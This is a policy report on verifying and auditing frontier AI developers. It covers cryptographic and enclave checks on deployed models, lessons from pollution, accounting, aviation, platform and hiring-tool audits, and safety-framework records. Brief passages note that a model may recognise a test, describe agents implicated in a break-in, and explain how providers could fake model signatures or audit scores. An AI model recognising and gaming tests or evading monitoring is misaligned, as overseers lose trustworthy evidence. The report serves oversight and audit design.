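| Attestable Audits (2025) | Enclave without a GPU | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | About 110 times slower than a GPU |
| Google DeepMind pilot (2026) | GPU enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not reported | Under 5%, by Nvidia's estimate |
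| Sable (2026) | Cryptographic proof, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times normal running time |
| FlashProve (2026) | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second | 71 to 93 times normal processing time |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, similar to what Song gives. No company would accept that for all its customers' requests, but an audit involves far fewer requests. At Sable's speed and price, proving 200 answers of 4,096 tokens each would take about five hours on one GPU and cost about $13.

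Larkfield still could not simply use Sable on Lark, because each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of the answer.

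Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and their results vary a little with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs one exact answer, so the engineers replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranked the same next token first as the original did in 86.3 per cent of cases. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the original in 6.8 per cent of cases on one set of text and 9.4 per cent on another. Benchmark scores can be much closer. Sable's versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Larkfield would still have to show the same for Lark, or serve customers the whole-number version.

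*zkLLMPoT* (Xia et al., 2026) comes closer to proving an evaluation. It certifies how well a committed model performs, by the measure used in its training, on text the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, proving the parts of the calculation that it covers took 131 seconds, and verifying the proof took less than half a second.

Another way to save time is to prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampling to a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run. Sampling gives less certainty than a full proof. Song's system, which also samples, would by default accept a response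 even if the provider skipped just under half of the calculation.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Auditors can already look for a swapped model, without enclaves or proofs, by comparing statistical patterns in its answers. A language model asked repeatedly for a random number will give some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. *One Token Is Enough* uses such single-token answers to identify models. Larkfield's auditor could record Lark's answers during the evaluation, then put the same questions to the public service at different times of day through an ordinary customer account. If Larkfield switched to a smaller model in the evenings, the pattern would probably change.

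More sensitive tests need more access. *API-TAIL* (2026) takes one response to each of many ordinary prompts and calculates how likely the claimed model would have been to write it. If too many responses are improbable, another model probably wrote them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider supply compact hashes of the model's internal activity. Solberg notes that the checker needs a copy of the model to compare them with. A copy is easy to get for an open model like Llama, but for Lark, the auditor would need Larkfield to provide a trusted reference copy, perhaps inside an enclave.

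Checking signatures takes few resources, but it gives only a probability that the model was swapped. Harmless differences between servers can look like a swap, while a small change to the weights may go unnoticed. *API-TAIL* also cites work showing that a provider can fake some signatures. The method is therefore good for finding careless or cost-cutting substitutions, but not for catching a company that has prepared for the test.

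Stronger checks on deployed models may arrive fairly soon, since developers want them too. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a research meeting thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would also help developers detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has researched servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data, and in 2025 it called this scheme an early sketch. For now, noze reports, companies can show auditors their logs as evidence about a model in use, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logging off unless the customer turns it on. Tamper-evident logs would be a quick improvement, although they can't stop a company from recording something false.

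### How many results should an auditor re-run?

The oldest method is to repeat some of the work. If a share f of a large number of reported results is false, and the auditor re-runs k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is 1 − (1 − f)^k, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 clean trials.

| Share of results that are false | Chance that 20 re-runs catch one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
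|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 4% | 56% | 74 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Re-running 20 questions is likely to expose widespread fabrication, but it can easily miss a few well-chosen false results, which are enough to change the outcome when a score is near a threshold. Suppose Lark answered 124 of the 200 questions correctly, a score of 62 per cent, which would require Larkfield to add its filters. Larkfield could mark eight of those answers wrong, report 58 per cent and avoid the expense. Only 4 per cent of the results would be false, and an auditor who re-ran 20 questions would have little better than an even chance of finding any of them. An auditor should therefore re-run more questions when a score is close to a threshold, and preferably the whole test if it has only 200.

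Larkfield must also hand over all 200 answers, or a hash of them, before the auditor picks which 20 to repeat. If Larkfield knew the choice in advance, it could report those 20 truthfully and falsify others.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises any false result they see. But Lark may answer the same question differently when asked again, and Solberg notes that one changed token can alter everything that follows it. Xia and colleagues mention methods that remove this variation, which would make a mismatch much stronger evidence of a false result. Without them, the auditor has to allow some disagreement, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within that allowance. The auditor also has to know that the re-run uses the same model, so even this simple method works best if Larkfield has published a hash.

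### A faithful record of the wrong test

These protocols can show that Larkfield ran a test as described, but not that the test measures the right risk. The signature would be just as valid on a score from textbook questions, or from a test that Lark had recognised.

Secrecy can make a bad test harder to correct. In the double-blind pilot, Google could not see the questions or answers, so it could not have objected to a badly worded question or an unfair mark. A neutral expert could review a sample for both sides, but then one more person would know the questions.

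Some important tests are also hard to run inside an enclave. A list of questions fits easily, but in AISI's Zero Energy test a model spends hours attacking a simulated company network. Trask and colleagues only speculate that enclaves might help with hacking tests, for example by stopping at once if a model altered its own software.

These methods also can't show that Larkfield has no other model. A hash identifies the file that Larkfield chose to submit, and an enclave's report covers only what runs inside it. Auditors would still need the computing records and interviews of a whole-company audit to find Larkfield's unreleased research model.

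## What happened when other industries relied on audits?

Governments have long relied on private auditors to check company accounts and factory pollution, and more recently online platforms and hiring software. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from scandals and inspections, which cannot show what would have happened under different rules. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat does show this, because researchers changed the rules for half of a group of factories and kept them the same for the rest.

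### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases in three seasons, then reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

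Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes the experiment. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid $480 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

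The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of the plants for two years of new rules:

- A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
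- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
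| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Chimney dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for chimney dust, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, perhaps because these showed compliance without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

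Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

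Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because more accurate audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for plants only slightly over the limit.

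Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so their experiment cannot show whether central payment, random assignment or back-checks would work alone. There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise back-check. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts need one another, because an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it, and still gains from a reputation for leniency if it needs the client to rehire it.

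Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking for general use in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who recheck the audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

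Lark scored 54 per cent, a little below Larkfield's limit of 60, and Gujarat's auditors often reported figures just under the limit too. The researchers could see that there were too many such readings because they had data from hundreds of plants, but nobody could see that pattern in one score from one developer. The random draw would also be less useful in AI, because the experiment began with 42 audit firms and a state might find only two or three groups qualified to audit Larkfield. Even with so few, Larkfield could not dismiss an auditor for writing a harsh report.

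Back-checks would transfer better. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's work, by re-running some of the biology questions and checking whether the board saw the score. Larkfield might change Lark before the second team arrived, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Back-checkers would also need an agreed way of measuring, which is a harder problem. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, but experts have no comparable method for estimating how much Lark would help a novice make a weapon.

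### Who checks the accountants?

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could lose much more than an audit fee if it upset Enron.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

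Each year PCAOB inspectors re-examine a sample of audits at the largest firms. Their most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, inspectors found such deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed across all inspected firms in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so these rates are not typical of all audits, but they are still high for a mature profession. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

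The four largest firms have done better, but their record is hard to interpret. Their combined deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that it fell again to 8 per cent in 2025, when the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, which suggests that either the audits got much better or the inspections changed.

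There is reason to doubt the inspections. The PCAOB's chair was forced out in July 2025, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the latest results came from "a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program". The board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). But some of the improvement is probably real, because the rates had started to fall in 2024, under the old leadership, and the PCAOB credited its own efforts at the time.

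Public inspection has at least revealed a weakness that clients and investors could not see. But its figures depend on how strict the inspectors are, which can change with a new government. A public overseer of AI auditors would be open to the same pressure.

Financial auditors also have two advantages that AI auditors lack. They apply detailed accounting rules, and they can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds. No outside institution has a record of how dangerous Lark is. Investors want honest accounts because they lose money when the accounts are false. People whom a frontier model might harm may never have bought anything from its developer, so they have little influence over how carefully anyone audits it.

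AI auditing, like accounting, has few auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but they conclude from recent American history that this does not keep reports reliable without public oversight.

### Boeing's inspectors and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a new design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. People could make the same argument for letting Larkfield's staff certify Lark.

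Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 internal survey of Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

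This was delegated certification, not an independent audit, and a single disaster cannot prove that FAA engineers would have caught the fault. But the officials were judging an earlier, milder version of the software, just as an AI auditor may judge a model that the developer has since changed. A duty to report important changes would help only if someone outside Larkfield knew enough to notice when a report was missing or misleading. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

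Aviation had better ways to measure safety than AI has, and a better remedy when a product proved unsafe. Regulators grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet within days of the second crash, whereas nobody could recall a stolen copy of Lark's weights.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer precedent because it makes companies hire auditors to judge risks that have no agreed method of measurement. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The European Commission's rules for these audits give auditors "a special role" in assessing compliance early on.

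The companies have now published three rounds of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examines the latest round, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives detailed figures for the second. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. It found that auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, though they gave negative opinions on only 6 per cent of individual obligations, down from 11 per cent the year before.

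The auditors could be strict when the duty was specific. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it, and 43 per cent of the reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. The Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to public health and fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing and reducing these risks.

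For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment. They did not say that any particular launch should have had one, since that would have meant deciding what counts as critical. An auditor who had to judge Larkfield's 60 per cent threshold could give the same reason for commenting only on the paperwork.

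*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices in the first round. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) criticises auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risks. It found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed guidance from an industry group and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG reports that X then received no negative opinions on individual obligations,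 and that the overall opinion was negative only because of the number of open investigations.

The Act allows companies to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. Still, it received a critical report, replaced its auditor and then got a milder report. Random assignment in Gujarat prevented companies from switching auditors in this way. Under the guidance that BDO followed, auditors also give no opinion on the subjects that worry the regulator most. In the first round, that guidance had already led auditors to withhold opinions on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

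These audits will soon apply to a frontier developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* (Telecompaper) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties. OpenAI's auditor will have to decide what managing a systemic risk well means for a chatbot, and three rounds of platform audits offer little guidance.

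### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

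Very few employers have published an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 116 audits up to November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent use software to track job applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

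The published audits often reveal little. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants had belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was still 28 per cent. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Some companies nevertheless advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, without publishing how many applicants were in each group.

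The city did little to find these problems. In a December 2025 review, the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

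Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI, sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. But the city declined to search for employers who break the law, citing limited resources, and will continue to rely mainly on complaints. Complaints are a weak way to enforce a law about hiring software, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

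Coverage should be a smaller problem in AI, because a state can list the companies above a threshold for computing power and revenue much more easily than it can find every employer with a hiring tool. But the lack of a pass mark would do just as much damage. If the law required only publication, Larkfield could publish an alarming result, comply fully, and still advertise Lark as "independently audited".

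### What mattered more than having an audit

About 70 per cent of the plants in Gujarat submitted audits, whichever rules they were under. The reform made the audits far more truthful but barely changed how many were submitted, so the number of audits is a poor measure of whether an auditing system works.

The most widely supported feature is having someone repeat part of the auditor's work. Back-checks were part of the package that worked in Gujarat, PCAOB inspectors found many audits that lacked enough evidence for their conclusions, and New York's comptroller found many more problems than the city had found. This feature is also among the easiest to copy when there are few developers, because one small team could check the audits of all of them.

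It also matters who can replace the auditor. The evidence is the Gujarat package, in which plants could not choose their auditors, and X's change of auditor, which is only one case. If there are too few auditors to assign them at random, a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short might have much of the same effect. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one would at Larkfield.

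Neither feature helps much if the auditor has nothing definite to check or if nobody acts on the result. Platform auditors were strict about notices to users but vague about systemic risk. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up only where they faced severe penalties.

The Illinois audit duty has some of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old system. From 2028, Larkfield will choose and pay its own auditor, and the Act's audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work. Illinois does require developers to publish their audit reports, so outsiders can at least look for mistakes. New York's employers also had to publish summaries, and researchers and the comptroller found most of the known problems by working from them.

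## What would developers have to do?

Platform auditors were strict when a duty was specific and said little when it was vague. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so it largely decides how specific its audited duties are. It also decides which records to keep, which staff may talk to the auditor and what happens to the findings.

### Turning a promise into a test

Some promises in current frameworks are fairly easy to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and sharing the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. If Anthropic determines that a model only staff can use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days.

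Suppose Larkfield copied that last promise. Its auditor would have to turn it into something like this:

| Step | At Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Larkfield publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed |
| Evidence | A dated list of all internal models, their test results, the signed determinations and the published analyses |
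| Test | For each model, find out when staff compared its risks with the published analyses, then count the days from any determination to publication |
| Possible finding | "Larkfield made its determination on March 3 and published on April 14. It missed the deadline by 12 days." |

The auditor needs the list of all internal models because a model that Larkfield had failed to assess would not appear in the published analyses. The promise also has a gap, because the 30 days start when the company "determines" that a model is riskier. If staff saw alarming results on February 10 and nobody signed a determination until March 3, those three weeks would not count. Larkfield could close the gap by promising a decision within ten days of the results. Whether a model is "significantly" riskier would still be a matter of judgement, but the auditor could ask for written reasons.

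Other promises are too vague for an auditor to test. In the same policy, Anthropic says it will "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are risky. If Larkfield made that promise, an auditor might establish that its staff had spent 900 hours investigating, but could not say whether that was significant, and so could not show that Larkfield had broken the promise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses similar wording for a more important decision. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" danger threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An auditor could check that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had recommended safeguards and that the company had adopted them, but only an adequacy assessment could address whether they were sufficient. This wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,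 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

More specific rules would expose more mistakes. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model attempt a question several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026). If a framework names the techniques, an auditor can spot a missing one by reading the test scripts.

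But a framework can be too specific. Anthropic replaced some of the tests named in its policy with tests it considered better, then found that the policy might have required a formal amendment first. A company should not have to run a poor test because an old policy requires it. Larkfield could fix the deadline, the threshold and the people who must see the score, and let staff replace the 200 questions if they record their reasons before they see any new results.

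### The incentive to promise less

According to the same review, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late under a policy that required one every three months. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that the delay had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. That explanation is plausible, and the lapse was trivial. Still, loosening a rule is often the easiest way to comply with it, and a developer that expects an audit has one more reason to loosen its rules.

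Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

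Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That could be true, and so could the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's rewrite shows how much the meaning of a clean compliance report can change. The old promise about "acceptable levels" was vague, but it gave a reviewer grounds to object to a release. Anthropic now promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and the policy says this review will not focus on outcomes. Under version 3.4, a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time and have no grounds to comment on the risk. The rewrite is not evidence that audits weaken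 frameworks, because Anthropic's stated reasons for it had nothing to do with audits.

A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the audited document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements. Its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies OpenAI's risk process to released models but only "in some cases" to models in internal use. Having two documents makes sense, because a company may aim higher when a missed goal is not a legal violation. But an auditor who examined only the legal document would not check the more demanding promises.

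The best remedy is to assess the framework's adequacy in the same audit. Larkfield would gain little by deleting its 40-hour rule if a second group of assessors then asked whether the remaining rules were enough. These assessors could compare Larkfield's framework with those of its competitors, since twelve companies had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

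Even a pure compliance audit could make it easier to see when a company weakens its promises. The auditor could list every promise the company had dropped or loosened since the last audit, with the company's reasons, and judge each action by the rules in force at the time. Anthropic already publishes old versions of its policy and marked-up copies of several small updates, although its page lists no marked-up copy for the February rewrite. Auditors should also distinguish small lapses from serious ones. If a test run three days late counted as heavily as a test never run, Larkfield would have good reason to delete the deadline from its policy.

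### The records an auditor would need

Larkfield might follow all its rules and still fail an audit because it kept no records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence auditors would need at each stage of a model's life. The table below draws on that list and adds exceptions and computing use.

| Record | What it should contain | What an auditor could check |
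|---|---|---|
| Model versions | A hash of each version, its filters and settings, and its dates of use | Whether customers got the version that staff tested |
| Evaluation logs | Every run, including abandoned ones, with the exact prompts and scoring rules | Whether the score is reproducible and any runs are missing |
| Release decisions | Who decided, what they had read and who objected | Whether a release went ahead despite an unresolved objection |
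| Exceptions | The rule, the reason, the approver and an end date | Whether "temporary" exceptions ever ended |
| Incidents | Alerts, near misses, response times and repairs | Whether the repair dealt with the cause |
| Internal deployments | Each model in use, its users and its permissions | Whether staff assessed the model before using it widely |
| Computing use | Computing time for each project | Whether any large block of time is unexplained |

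Small omissions can make a record useless. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results may depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. If Larkfield recorded the 54 per cent but not the temperature, an auditor who got 61 per cent would not know whether the staff had made a mistake or used a different setting.

Gomez and colleagues sensibly suggest that auditors search the records of release decisions for cases in which the framework stopped or substantially changed a release. Larkfield may have had no such case because all its models were well below the thresholds. If several were close and the framework still never affected a release, the auditor should ask whether anyone consults it before deciding.

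Developers have started to improve their records. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the written safety argument that should precede any major run of reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, the guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Such a system could also help an auditor account for computing time. Anthropic plans to centralise the logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct by people or models.

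These are mostly plans. OpenAI was still putting its guidelines into practice when it published them, and an outsider can't tell from a company's description of its records whether they are complete. Close monitoring also takes a lot of computing. According to Constantin, the monitoring OpenAI added after the Hugging Face incident requires about 20 per cent more.

Companies must also avoid destroying evidence by accident. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, says that before the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' activity crashed the service they were using as a message board. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service. METR later received many of the agents' messages, but investigators can't easily judge the importance of those they haven't seen.

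Routine deletion can do the same damage. Gomez and colleagues wrote an illustrative audit finding in which a company had deleted important conversation data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated an incident. They recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. Larkfield could adopt that rule, have every serious alert suspend deletion automatically, and require engineers to copy a damaged system before they repair it. Limiting the longer period to flagged conversations would protect most customers' privacy.

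### What staff can add

Gomez and colleagues argue that auditors need interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which staff demonstrate how they carry out a procedure, to learn how controls work in practice. They cite Equifax as a warning that oversight can look sound on paper while technical controls fail. The credit-reporting company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents when hackers broke into it in 2017, but its staff had failed to fix known weaknesses, and the hackers used them. At Larkfield, the minutes might show that the board saw Lark's score before release, while an engineer might mention that the board saw it only 20 minutes before, when the announcement was already written.

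The auditor should choose whom to interview, including people who objected to a decision, and speak to them without their managers. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which helps because many people can then tell whether the public version is misleading. Its staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the official who runs it. The board receives a quarterly update on these breach reports. An auditor could pick ten of these breach reports and find out what the company did about each.

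Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois act will soon require large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting process and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. It is reasonable to seek confidential advice about an audit, but if Larkfield sent every frank memo about Lark through its lawyers and then claimed privilege, the auditor would see only the polished documents. Larkfield should separate legal advice from ordinary safety records before the audit begins.

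### An internal audit department

A company may change between an outside auditor's visits, perhaps every week. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers also set up an internal audit department, as banks and listed companies commonly do, to check the company's own controls all year and report to the board.

Auditors would work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests show what the model can do and whether its filters withstand attack. At the system level, they would examine the safeguards around the model, such as protection of the weights, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would look at who makes decisions and whether the board gets the information it needs. Work on the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs the scarcest experts and goes out of date fastest. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay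 valid for longer, but they could miss a failure like the one at Equifax.

The head of the department, the chief audit executive, would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. In Gomez and colleagues' example, the auditors spend 100 days on evaluations of hacking ability, 100 on filters and 80 on incident response. The auditors would review stable areas yearly and fast-changing ones more often. If something unexpected happened, they could complete a limited review in six to eight weeks.

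A developer can staff its internal audit team with employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may say they aren't independent. An auditor recruited from the safety team might have to judge a filter they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and seems more independent, but the developer has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the developer consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. A developer can change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

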